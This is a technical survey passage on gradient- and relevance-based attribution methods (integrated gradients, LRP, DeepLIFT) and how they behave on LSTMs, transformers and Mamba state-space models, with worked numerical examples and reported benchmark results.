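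| Integrated gradients | $(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$ | $m$ | 0.995 for $x' = 0$ |

In practice, a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5 per cent of the exact value. With a single point and a zero baseline, the formula reduces to gradient times input, as *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) also notes.

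All four methods depend only on the function the network computes, so two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if their layers differ. This property is called implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists it as a property of SmoothGrad and notes that LRP lacks it.

### Why integrated gradients satisfy completeness

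Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))$ be the output at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$. Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the integrated gradients, which therefore equals $f(x) - f(x')$. The argument holds even if the function has kinks, and networks built from sigmoids, rectifiers and pooling layers meet its conditions. Completeness therefore holds for both convolutional networks and LSTMs, as it does with Shapley values.

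The same argument works for any smooth path between the two points, but Sundararajan and colleagues prove that only the straight line always gives equal attributions to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values.

### Saturation

The function $\tanh(3x)$ rises steeply from zero and is saturated, or almost flat, by $x = 1$, where its slope is $3(1 - 0.995^2) = 0.030$. Gradient times input therefore attributes 0.030 to the only feature, although setting that feature to zero would remove the entire output of 0.995. SmoothGrad hardly helps because most of the noisy copies also lie on the flat part. Integrated gradients includes the steep part and recovers the full 0.995 if the points are close enough together. Ten points give 0.85 and fifty give 0.97.

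Rectifiers can saturate too. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and then stays flat, so its gradient at $x = 2$ is zero.

Gradient explanations also depend on which output is differentiated. A classifier usually converts raw class scores into probabilities, and a probability near 1 can hardly rise further. At a probability of 0.999, the derivative with respect to the class's own raw score is only about 0.001. Poerner and colleagues found that gradients of the raw score mostly did as well as gradients of the probability, or better. The main exception was two-class sentiment analysis, where a network can raise the probability of "positive" by lowering the score for "negative". The gradient of the raw "positive" score misses that evidence.

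### From an embedding's gradient to a word's score

A greyscale pixel is one number and has one derivative. A colour pixel has three, and Sundararajan and colleagues sum the integrated gradients of its three channels. A word with a 300-number embedding has 300 derivatives, and the method of reducing them to one score affects the explanation much more than it does for a colour pixel.

One way to score a word is to take the L2 norm of the gradient vector, $\|\nabla_{e_t} f\|$, where $e_t$ is the embedding of the word at position $t$. Another is to take the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, $e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} f$, which is gradient times input summed over the embedding dimensions. Suppose a linear sentiment model adds $0.6$ times the first number and $0.2$ times the second number in each word's embedding to its score. The embedding is $(1, 0.5)$ for "good" and $(-1, 0.5)$ for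 "bad". The gradient is $(0.6, 0.2)$ for both words, so its L2 norm is 0.63 for both. The dot products are 0.7 for "good" and −0.5 for "bad", which are the amounts the two words add to the score.

The norm of the gradient measures how fast the output would change if the embedding moved in the direction of steepest increase, even if no word lies in that direction. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding corresponds to a change that makes more sense for text, because it is the derivative with respect to the 1 in the word's one-hot vector. For integrated gradients, the equivalent step is to sum the attributions over the embedding dimensions, which preserves completeness, while taking their norm does not.

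Poerner and colleagues found that the L2 norm performed poorly, especially on recurrent networks, and assumed this was because it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Arras and colleagues used the squared norm but omitted its results on an arithmetic task because it performed so badly. Some of the early disappointment with gradients on text may therefore be due to the norm rather than the gradients.

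### Gates and long sequences

An LSTM's gates are sigmoids. The derivative of a sigmoid with value $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is at most 0.25 and falls to 0.0099 when the gate is at 0.01 or 0.99. Suppose "not" lowers the input gate at the next word from 0.5 to 0.01. This keeps almost all of the next word's signal out of the cell, but the gate is now on the flat part of its curve, so very little of the gradient flows back through it to "not". As a result, "not" gets little credit for closing the gate.

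The gradient also passes through every step between a word and the output, and each step multiplies it by further factors. A low attribution can be accurate, because the forget gates along the cell state shrink both the gradient and the word's contribution, but it is wrong when the gradient shrinks and the word's effect on the output does not.

A single recurrent unit is enough to produce this error. Let $h_1 = \tanh(3x_1)$ and $h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1})$ for later steps. If $x_1 = 1$, the hidden state stays near 0.995 indefinitely, and if $x_1 = -1$, it stays near −0.995. The unit thus retains the sign of the first input, but each step multiplies the gradient by about 0.03, so after ten steps the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is less than $10^{-15}$.

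Integrated gradients with a zero baseline should attribute 0.995 to $x_1$, since completeness still holds, but this value is harder to compute. Over ten steps, the slope at zero is $3^{10} = 59{,}049$, and nearly all of the rise in the output occurs in a tiny interval just above zero. A sum over the hundred points $0.01, 0.02, \ldots, 1$ misses this interval and gives a result close to zero. Comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in the output, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, would reveal the error.

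Real recurrent networks are less extreme, but they seem to need finer steps. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 points for an LSTM translation system because the network was highly nonlinear. When the system translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, the method attributed "morgen" mostly to "morning" and "und" mostly to "and". These matches make the attributions plausible, but they are weak evidence that the attributions are faithful.

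Plain gradients gave poor results on an LSTM that sorted newsgroup posts. Poerner and colleagues attributed this to saturation, because the cell state can grow large and push the tanh that follows it onto its flat part. They expected integration to fix the problem, but integrating over 50 points hardly helped. They also suggested that the sum needed smaller intervals, but they tested neither idea directly. Gradients worked better on the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. They suggest that this may be because the GRU's hidden values stay between −1 and 1, where tanh and the sigmoid are roughly linear.

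### Why convolutional networks with rectifiers suffer less

A rectifier has a derivative of 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not, so an active unit passes the gradient on without shrinking it. Max pooling passes the whole gradient to the largest value. As long as a change in the input leaves the same units active and the same values largest, the network is a linear function and the gradient describes it exactly. If the layers have no constant terms, this gives

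$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

so gradient times input satisfies completeness for a zero baseline and also equals a common form of LRP. With constant terms, the sum misses whatever they contribute.

Depth also matters. In Kim's convolutional text network, each word's signal passes through one rectifier and one maximum before the final layer, however long the sentence is, whereas in a recurrent network the signal from the first word of a 50-word sentence passes through 50 steps. Poerner and colleagues found the dot product competitive on their convolutional network, and they too suggest that this is because active rectifiers are linear.

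Gradients can still miss relevant words in these networks. If "terrible" and "awful" both activate the same filter, max pooling keeps only the stronger response, and the other word gets no gradient through that filter. An inactive rectifier also blocks the gradient, even if a moderate change in the input would activate it. Integrated gradients can capture some of what the plain gradient misses, because different units may be active at other points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network of Kim's design that predicted what type of answer a question called for. The method identified sensible cues such as "how many" and "total number", but also showed that the network associated the name "charles" with yes/no questions.

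### Paths through real words

Integrated gradients averages a network's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. If the baseline is a black image, the intermediate points are darker versions of the photograph, which an image network can usually still process. But a point halfway between a zero embedding and the embedding of "good" usually doesn't correspond to any word. All the words of a sentence move along the path together, so the network computes gradients on entire sentences of such points. These inputs are off-distribution, and the network's gradients there may be as unreliable as its outputs.

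Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that it passes close to real words. Starting from a word's embedding, their method proceeds as follows:

1. Search the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary for a suitable next word, the anchor.
2. Adjust the anchor's coordinates where necessary, so that every coordinate moves steadily towards the baseline. The adjusted point is the next point on the path.
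3. Repeat from the anchor until the path has the required number of points and ends at the baseline.
4. At each point, multiply the gradient by the distance to the next point in each coordinate, and add up the products.

Sanyal and Ren tested the method on three transformers, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, each with three collections of film reviews. Their main score is the log-odds, for which they masked the 20 per cent of words with the highest attributions and averaged the logarithm of the ratio of the new to the old probability of the predicted class. A lower score is better. With DistilBERT on SST-2, a set of sentences from reviews, integrated gradients scored −0.95 and the best discretised path −1.26. Masking the top words therefore cut the probability, on a geometric average, to 39 per cent of its original value with integrated gradients and to 28 per cent with the discretised path.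 They report better results than the other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and data.

The discretised paths also ran closer to real words, but this closeness correlated only weakly with the log-odds (0.32 on average). For DistilBERT, choosing anchors at random from the whole vocabulary still achieved about 90 per cent of the improvement on one of the three collections and about 65 per cent on another. The search for neighbouring words therefore accounts for only part of the gain.

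Completeness also becomes harder to achieve numerically. Adding points to a straight path reduces the error of the sum, but adding anchors to a discretised path makes it longer, and Sanyal and Ren found that the error grew. They reduced the error by inserting midpoints between the anchors.

### The baseline matters more than the path

Sanyal and Ren used the embedding of the padding token, which fills up short sentences, as their baseline. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) replaced it with the mask token, which stands in for hidden words during the training of BERT and similar models. This reversed the ranking, with the straight path now having better log-odds than the discretised path in all nine combinations. For DistilBERT on SST-2, the new baseline alone improved the straight path's log-odds from −0.95 to −1.96, a much larger gain than the discretised path had brought.

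In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) tried to improve the discretised path by choosing evenly spaced points on the straight line and then looking for a word near each. They measured a median completeness error of 15 to 31 per cent, against 30 to 110 per cent for the earlier discretised method, and reported better scores than both earlier methods in almost all comparisons. However, they used a mask baseline for their own method, while their figures for integrated gradients on SST-2 match those that Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding, so the comparison changes both the path and the baseline. The new path has no clear advantage over a straight line from the mask token when its results are compared with Enguehard's.

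| Method, DistilBERT on SST-2 | Baseline | Log-odds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Padding | −0.95 | Sanyal and Ren |
| Discretised path | Padding | −1.26 | Sanyal and Ren |
| Uniform discretised path | Mask | −1.65 | Sinha Roy and Kundu |
| Discretised path | Mask | −1.69 | Enguehard |
| Integrated gradients | Mask | −1.96 | Enguehard |
| One word at a time | Mask | −2.02 | Enguehard |

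The last row is Enguehard's method, which moves one word along a straight line from the mask token and keeps the others fixed, so the network never processes a sentence in which every word is partway between the mask token and its real embedding. It had the best log-odds in eight of the nine combinations. By completeness, the attributions within a word's embedding sum to the difference between the output for the full sentence and the output with that word masked, which is the word's occlusion score. Enguehard divides all the scores in a sentence by a common factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Apart from numerical error, plain occlusion with a mask token would therefore rank the words identically, using one forward run per word and one for the full sentence. Enguehard's method took around five days to explain 2,000 long reviews for BERT on one graphics processor. This equivalence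 also makes the method's good scores less surprising, since the tests themselves mask words.

Finer integration made little difference on these transformers. When Enguehard increased the number of integration points from 50 to 250 for BERT on SST-2, the completeness error fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but the log-odds only improved from −0.981 to −0.999. Fifty points were already nearly enough for BERT, but an LSTM may need more.

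### Checks from 2025 and 2026

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers zero, mask, padding and average embeddings as baselines for RoBERTa, and warns that attributions are reliable only if the baseline is appropriate. It recommends a baseline whose output is close to zero, so that the attributions account for the whole output. Sinha Roy and Kundu had already found that mask tokens meet this criterion better than padding. On an input of 100 tokens, their model's output was 0.07 for masks and 1.12 for padding.

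*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compared a score based on the gradient at the input with a version integrated from a zero baseline, and concluded that integrated gradients performs poorly on large language models. It attributed distortions in the integrated scores to the part of the path outside the training distribution. But a zero baseline is a weak test of the method, because using a trained mask token as the baseline had given much better results on smaller models.

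*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token instead of a zero baseline in a diffusion language model. The model learns to fill in masked words at any position, so its mask token represents missing information. The paper describes every point on the path from mask to word as a state the model was trained on. This seems too generous, because training covers only the two ends of the path, and a point halfway between them is neither a mask nor a word.

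*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) notes that even when a discretised path gives each position in a genome a valid value, it can produce a combination that nobody has. Similarly, a sentence made of real words can make no sense as a whole. To avoid this, the paper builds the path from genotypes that occur in the data.

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) keeps the straight-line path but averages over baselines sampled along it, so that the result depends less on any one baseline. If the samples are spread evenly, this gives more weight to gradients near the input, and the attributions sum to the difference between the output and its average along the path. For $\tanh(3x)$ at $x = 1$, the attribution is 0.225, compared with 0.995 for standard integrated gradients, so the saturation problem partly returns.

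The tests of discretised paths and the mask baseline all used transformers. An LSTM classifier trained in the usual way has never processed a mask token and has not learned to treat any embedding as a missing word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes the same point about models that generate text one word at a time, for which zero and padding embeddings are both outside the training distribution.

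## Propagating relevance backwards through convolutions, gates and state-space layers

Gradient methods propagate the output's gradient back through the network, and this gradient nearly vanishes wherever a unit is saturated. LRP, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, propagates the output score instead, and a unit's relevance is its share of that score. The original rules for dividing relevance cover weighted sums, activation functions and pooling, which is enough for most convolutional networks but not for an LSTM.

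### The epsilon rule for weighted sums

Suppose that unit $k$ computes $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$ and has received relevance $R_k$. The epsilon rule passes this relevance to the units below as follows:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k.$$

Each input to a sum gets a share of the relevance in proportion to the term it adds. The same rule works for convolutional layers, where a pixel collects a share from every patch that contains it. Max pooling passes all the relevance to the largest value. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) notes that most versions of LRP pass relevance through activation functions unchanged, even if the functions are curved.

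The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero. If two terms of 0.51 and −0.50 add up to 0.01, and the unit has a relevance of 1, the shares without $\epsilon$ are 51 and −50. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, they become 25.5 and −25, which sum to 0.5, so $\epsilon$ has absorbed half of the relevance. The constant $b_k$ also absorbs some. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, describe a variant that conserves the total exactly by spreading these losses evenly over the inputs, but they don't use it by default.

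The gamma rule also limits such cancellation by replacing each weight $w$ with $w + \gamma\max(0,w)$ in both the numerator and the denominator. If the inputs are positive and $\gamma = 0.25$, the shares in the example become 4.6 and −3.6. As $\gamma$ grows, the negative share shrinks towards zero. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues report that using different rules in different layers, or a rule that keeps only positive contributions, works well for image networks. For convolutional networks that process text, they recommend the epsilon rule with a small $\epsilon$. This rule keeps the signs, which a sentiment classifier needs because a review usually contains evidence on both sides.

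### DeepLIFT: differences from a baseline

LRP divides the output itself, whereas DeepLIFT divides the difference between the output and its value at a baseline. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network on both the input and the baseline and record the change $\Delta$ in every unit. They then assign each input $x$ of a unit $y$ a multiplier $m$, such that $m\,\Delta x$ is the contribution of $x$ to $\Delta y$:

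$$m = w \;\text{ for a weighted sum}, \qquad m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x} \;\text{ for an activation function.}$$

The second formula is called the Rescale rule. Multipliers combine across layers as derivatives do in the chain rule, so one backward pass is enough, and the contributions satisfy completeness.

For $\tanh(3x)$ at $x = 1$, with a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT attributes the full output of 0.995 to $x$, while gradient times input attributes only 0.030. DeepLIFT also handles evidence that occurs twice. Take $f = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, where both features are 1 and the baseline is zero. The output is 1 and stays at 1 if either feature is set to zero, so occlusion gives both features a score of zero. The gradient is also zero for both. DeepLIFT compares the input with the case where both features are absent and attributes 0.5 to each.

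In DeepLIFT, constant terms cancel because they are the same for the input and the baseline. For a rectifier that computes $\max(0, x - 10)$, at $x = 11$, gradient times input attributes 11 to $x$ and −10 to the constant, although the output is 1. DeepLIFT attributes 1 to $x$. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) trained a convolutional network to recognise DNA sequences that contain both GATA and CAGATG in *Not Just A Black Box*, an earlier draft of the DeepLIFT paper. DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, but gradient times input missed GATA.

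For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the Rescale rule attributes the whole output to the smaller input, as integrated gradients does. To address this weakness, Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule in 2017, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately and comes closer to Shapley values.

### When the epsilon rule is only gradient times input

On many convolutional networks, LRP with a vanishing $\epsilon$ gives exactly the same scores as gradient times input. The proof works backwards from the output, where the relevance is $f$ and the derivative of $f$ with respect to itself is 1. Suppose that the two methods agree at some layer, so that $R_k = z_k\,\partial f/\partial z_k$. With $\epsilon = 0$, the next step down gives

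$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, z_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k} = a_j \sum_k w_{jk}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k} = a_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}.$$

The denominators in LRP cancel, so it still agrees with gradient × input. This also holds with rectifiers and max pooling. Under both methods, an active rectifier passes back all its relevance and an inactive one passes back none, while the largest value in a pool receives all the pool's relevance. Shrikumar and colleagues proved this equivalence in their 2016 draft, on the condition that the denominators include the constant terms. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing LRP using gradient × input because it requires no division or choice of $\epsilon$.

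Therefore, if LRP explains a rectifier network better than gradient times input does, the advantage must come from a larger $\epsilon$ or a different rule, such as the gamma rule.

The equivalence fails in an LSTM for two reasons. The first is that tanh and the sigmoid are curved. LRP passes the relevance $a\,\partial f/\partial a$ through an activation function $a = \varphi(z)$ unchanged, whereas gradient times input turns it into $z\,\varphi'(z)\,\partial f/\partial a$. The two agree only if $\varphi(z) = z\,\varphi'(z)$, which holds for straight lines through the origin and so for each half of a rectifier. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) expresses LRP as gradient times input with each slope $\varphi'(z)$ replaced by the ratio $\varphi(z)/z$. For tanh at $z = 3$, the ratio is 0.332 and the slope is 0.0099, so LRP passes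 back 34 times as much relevance as gradient times input.

This helps with saturated recurrent units. In the chain $h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1})$, where the gradient fell below $10^{-15}$ after ten steps, LRP carries the full 0.995 back to the first input. But that chain has only one input, so any method that conserves relevance would give the same result. The sigmoid is harder to handle. A gate at 0.5 has a weighted sum of exactly zero, so the epsilon rule would have to divide any relevance assigned to the gate among terms that cancel out.

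The second reason is multiplication. If $y = g\,s$, gradient times input assigns the full relevance of $y$, $g\,s\,\partial f/\partial y$, to each of the gate and the signal, so the total doubles.

### Four rules for a gate and a signal

An LSTM multiplies a gate by a signal three times at every step, so to apply LRP, researchers had to decide how to divide the relevance $R$ of each product $g\,s$ between the gate $g$ and the signal $s$. The table shows four proposals, each applied to a gate of 0.9 and a signal of −0.5, with $R$ set to their product, −0.45.

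| Rule | Gate | Signal | Gate, example | Signal, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | $0$ | $R$ | 0 | −0.45 |
| Proportional | $\frac{g}{g+s}R$ | $\frac{s}{g+s}R$ | −1.01 | 0.56 |
| Absolute-proportional | $\frac{\lvert g\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}R$ | $\frac{\lvert s\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}R$ | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Half each | $\frac{1}{2}R$ | $\frac{1}{2}R$ | −0.23 | −0.23 |

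All four rules conserve relevance, so conservation is not a reason to choose one over another. Arras and colleagues proposed the first in 2017. Other groups used the proportional rule for translation and reinforcement learning.

The proportional rule divides relevance as if the product were a sum. In the example, the negative signal made the product negative, yet the signal's relevance is positive, and the gate gets more than twice the amount there was to divide. Both shares grow in magnitude as the signal approaches $-g$. At a signal of −0.89, the gate gets −72 and the signal 71. A stabiliser in the denominator limits this growth, but Arras and colleagues needed $\epsilon = 0.2$ to keep the rule numerically stable on film reviews, compared with 0.001 for the other rules. In the example, an $\epsilon$ of 0.2 absorbs a third of the relevance. Taking absolute values prevents both the explosion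 and the change of sign, but it still compares the size of a gate with the size of a signal, which are different kinds of quantity.

DeepLIFT's approach puts two of the other rules in a new light. The 2016 draft includes a rule for products, which splits the joint effect of the two changes equally. With $g_0$ and $s_0$ as the values at the baseline,

$$R_g = s_0\,\Delta g + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta g\,\Delta s, \qquad R_s = g_0\,\Delta s + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta g\,\Delta s.$$

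If the baseline signal is 0 and the baseline gate is 0.5, the gate gets −0.10 and the signal −0.35. If the gate has the same value at the baseline as at the input, the signal gets all the relevance, as in the first rule. If the baseline gate is fully closed, each gets half. Choosing between these two rules therefore also means choosing what to compare the gate with.

The product rule seems to have had little influence on early work with LSTMs. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras and colleagues wrote, citing its developers, that DeepLIFT was not designed for products, and they called its extension to recurrent networks an open question. Poerner and colleagues combined the Rescale rule with the all-to-signal rule rather than with the product rule.

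### Should a gate get any relevance?

Arras and colleagues originally argued that gates should receive no relevance because a gate controls how much information passes but is not itself information. The gate's value still affects the explanation, because a nearly closed gate makes the product of gate and signal small, and the epsilon rule passes little relevance from the layer above to a small product.

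Their 2019 chapter adds an argument from deep Taylor decomposition, a framework that derives LRP rules from a first-order approximation. It models the relevance of the product as a function of the weighted sums $z_g$ and $z_s$ that feed the gate and the signal:

$$\hat{R}(z_g, z_s) = c\,\sigma(z_g)\tanh(z_s),$$

where $c$ is a constant. The framework approximates this function around a nearby point where it is zero. Since a sigmoid is never zero, every such point has $z_s = 0$, and the nearest one leaves $z_g$ unchanged. The first-order term for the gate is then zero, and the term for the signal is $c\,\sigma(z_g)\,z_s$.

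This derivation would be exact if the signal passed through a rectifier or had no activation function. With tanh, the first-order term overshoots. In the example with the gate at 0.9 and the signal at −0.5, it is −0.49 instead of −0.45, and for a saturated signal of −0.995 it is about three times too large. The rule avoids this error by assigning the signal the actual relevance of the product. The argument also depends on measuring from the nearest zero, which means choosing a baseline where the gate keeps its current value.

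The main argument against the rule is that some words act through gates. Suppose one word sets a gate to 0.9 and another supplies a signal of −0.5. If a different first word had set the gate to 0.1, the product would have been −0.05 instead of −0.45. The first word accounts for most of the size of the output, but all of the relevance goes to the second. The gate's value does affect the amount of relevance, but that is a weak defence when the first word gets none of it. Arras and colleagues left explicit markers out of an arithmetic test because it was unclear how much relevance a marker should get. A marker that indicates which number the network should store may act only through a gate.

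In a simplified LSTM whose cell inputs depend only on the current word, the all-to-signal rule gives each word in a sentence relevance in proportion to its term in the sum that makes up the final cell state, scaled so that the total equals the relevance of that state. Early words that the network has largely forgotten rightly receive little relevance, but an early word receives none for its effect on later gates.

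In a full LSTM, the cell input also depends on the previous hidden state, so relevance can reach "not" through the cell input of the next word. Arras and colleagues saw signs of this in 2017 when they explained the class "very negative". The word "not" counted as evidence for the class before "good" and against it before "horrible". Their network read each sentence in both directions, which may have helped, because "not" comes after the word it negates in the reversed sentence. So the rule can capture negation, but only to the extent that the network represents it in signals. The rule has done well in practice, and clearly beat the other three when Arras and colleagues deleted words from film reviews.

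### An LSTM that reads business records

The all-to-signal rule has also moved beyond text. Weinzierl, Zilker and colleagues (2020), in *XNAP*, used it to explain an LSTM that predicts the next activity in a business process. Each input is the record of one case, such as a support ticket, as a sequence of activities. They trained two-directional networks on two sets of records:

| Records | Cases | Events | Kinds of activity | Accuracy |
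|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets at a software company | 4,580 | 21,348 | 14 | 84.0% |
| Orders at a paint company (sample) | 24,938 | 104,172 | 31 | 75.5% |

This kind of data suits LRP in one respect. Each activity enters as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so there are no embedding dimensions with opposite signs to add up. But an input of zero contributes nothing to a weighted sum, so the epsilon rule gives it practically no relevance. If the network predicts that a loan will be rejected because nobody has added the missing details, the absent activity can't appear in the explanation. DeepLIFT could give the activity a score if it were present in the baseline.

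Weinzierl and colleagues displayed the relevance for two randomly chosen cases from each set, one with five events and one with eight. "Resolve ticket" had high relevance when the network predicted the end of the case, and "Record Invoice Receipt" had high relevance when it predicted "Clear Invoice". These explanations are plausible, but a simple table of which activity usually follows which would suggest the same links. Weinzierl and colleagues did not delete events or otherwise test faithfulness. XNAP therefore shows that the method runs on event records and produces results within seconds, but not that its explanations are right.

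### Where Mamba breaks conservation

Newer recurrent networks raise the same problem in more places. Mamba's recurrent layer, a selective state-space layer, computes

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the layer's input at step $t$ and $y_t$ its output. The network computes the matrices $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current input, so they act much like a forget gate, an input gate and an output gate. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, started from gradient times input and checked, layer by layer, whether relevance was conserved. They found three places where it was not.

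The first is the activation function, SiLU, which multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid, $y = x\,\sigma(x)$. At $x = 2$ the output is 1.76, but gradient times input gives 2.18 because the derivative also includes the effect of $x$ on the sigmoid. MambaLRP treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant during the backward pass, so gradient times input gives 1.76. This constant is the activation's output divided by its input, $\varphi(x)/x$, which LRP also uses for tanh.

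The second is the state-space layer. The input affects the output both directly and through the matrices $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$, and gradient times input counts both effects. MambaLRP treats the matrices as constants, so all the relevance goes to $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$, as in the all-to-signal rule for LSTMs.

The third is an additional gate that multiplies the output of the state-space layer. After the first two repairs, both factors are linear in the block's input, so gradient times input doubles the relevance. MambaLRP treats half of the product as constant, so each factor gets half of the relevance. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also tried treating one factor as constant, but this scored worse.

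The half rule works here even though it did very badly on LSTMs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues attribute this to the rule staying closer to the direction of the gradient. The type of gate probably matters too. An LSTM gate is a sigmoid between 0 and 1, whereas Mamba's is a SiLU of a weighted sum. Mamba's gate has no upper limit and can be negative, so it can carry content as well as control the flow.

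A user marks these quantities as constants in the software and computes gradient times input, which takes one forward and one backward pass. Conservation is still not exact, because bias terms in the linear and convolutional layers absorb some relevance.

### How much the repairs improve the explanations

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured faithfulness with a two-sided deletion test. They removed an input's features in order of relevance, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and computed the area between the two class-score curves. A random ranking scores about zero, and higher is better. The results below are for Vim-S, a Mamba model for images, on ImageNet photographs.

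| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 4.715 |
| Best attention-based method | 2.676 |
| LRP without the Mamba repairs | 2.548 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.217 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.209 |
| Gradient times input | −0.018 |

MambaLRP also came first on all four text collections. To find out which repair mattered most, they left out one at a time.

| Version | SST-2 (film reviews) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
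| All three repairs | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU repair | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate repair | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Without the state-space repair | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Nearly all of the loss comes from the state-space layer, where the error can build up over every step of the sequence. But the last row is puzzling, since a version with two of the three repairs scores far below LRP with none. The rules evidently interact, so making another layer conserve relevance doesn't always raise the score.

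Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then used the method to study how far back a Mamba language model draws on its context. They gave it 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) and had it continue each one by ten tokens. Most of the relevant tokens were close to the end, but some came from every part of the text. In one example, the model completed an album's release date, and the method traced the year 1972 to earlier dates in the text.

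Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say the same three repairs should work in other networks with similar parts. In xLSTM, some gates are exponentials instead of sigmoids and can exceed 1, and the network keeps its values in range by dividing the cell state by a running total. One could conserve relevance by treating both the gates and this total as constants. However, the original reason for giving gates no relevance was that they only let information through, which fits poorly with a gate that can amplify a signal.

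### MambaLIFT: giving the gates a share

Unlike MambaLRP, *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026; a preprint without peer review) gives the input-dependent parts of the state-space layer a share of the credit. It explains VMamba, an image network that reads a grid of image features as four sequences, one for each scan direction. It extends DeepLIFT, so the credit it divides is the difference between the class score for the image and the score for a baseline image.

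For products of two factors, MambaLIFT splits the joint effect equally, as the 2016 DeepLIFT draft does. VMamba also has a product of three factors, $\tau_t B_t u_t$, where $u_t$ is the input and $\tau_t$ is a step size that the network computes from it. Each factor gets the effect of its own change, half of each joint effect it has with one other factor, and a third of the joint effect of all three. These shares are the Shapley values for that product alone, but the explanation of the whole network is not a Shapley value.

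MambaLIFT's contributions matched the difference in class score with a typical relative error of about $10^{-7}$. MambaLRP's error against its own target was 31 per cent on the smaller VMamba model and 19 per cent on the larger one. Part of this error arises because VMamba has more constant terms than Vim-S, the model on which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested MambaLRP. These terms absorb relevance in LRP but cancel out in MambaLIFT.

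Faithfulness improved much less than conservation. In the two-sided deletion test on 1,000 photographs not used for tuning, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 on the smaller model and 3.81 on the larger one, compared with 3.88 and 3.72 for MambaLRP. Kakati and Puhan replaced deleted pixels with the average colour in this test. When they used a blurred version of the image instead, MambaLIFT's advantage almost disappeared, and the two methods were statistically equivalent on the larger model.

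Their tuning results also raise doubts about whether the shares for the gates caused the gain. With the average colour as its baseline, MambaLIFT reached at most 3.83 on the tuning images, slightly below MambaLRP's best score of 3.85. It scored higher than MambaLRP, at 4.10, only with an average over four random-noise baselines. The gamma rule for convolutional layers had a much larger effect. Without it, MambaLRP fell to 1.89 and MambaLIFT to 2.79. The tested models also lack the additional output gate for which MambaLRP uses the half rule, so the comparison doesn't test that choice.

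MambaLIFT is also far slower than MambaLRP. For the smaller model, MambaLIFT with four baselines took 3.2 seconds per explanation when the baselines were processed together and 8.7 seconds when they were processed one at a time, while MambaLRP took 0.06 seconds. Some of the difference is due to MambaLIFT's higher numerical precision.

Kakati and Puhan's most useful results show the limits of checking that relevance is conserved. They tried different ways of dividing the three-factor product, all of which conserved the total. When they assigned the joint effects to whichever factor changed last, the rank correlations with the original maps were only 0.83 and 0.85, depending on the order. Replacing the average-colour baseline with a black image gave a correlation of 0.11. They also deliberately introduced an error in the derivative of SiLU. The totals still added up, but a comparison with ordinary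 gradients for very small changes exposed the error.

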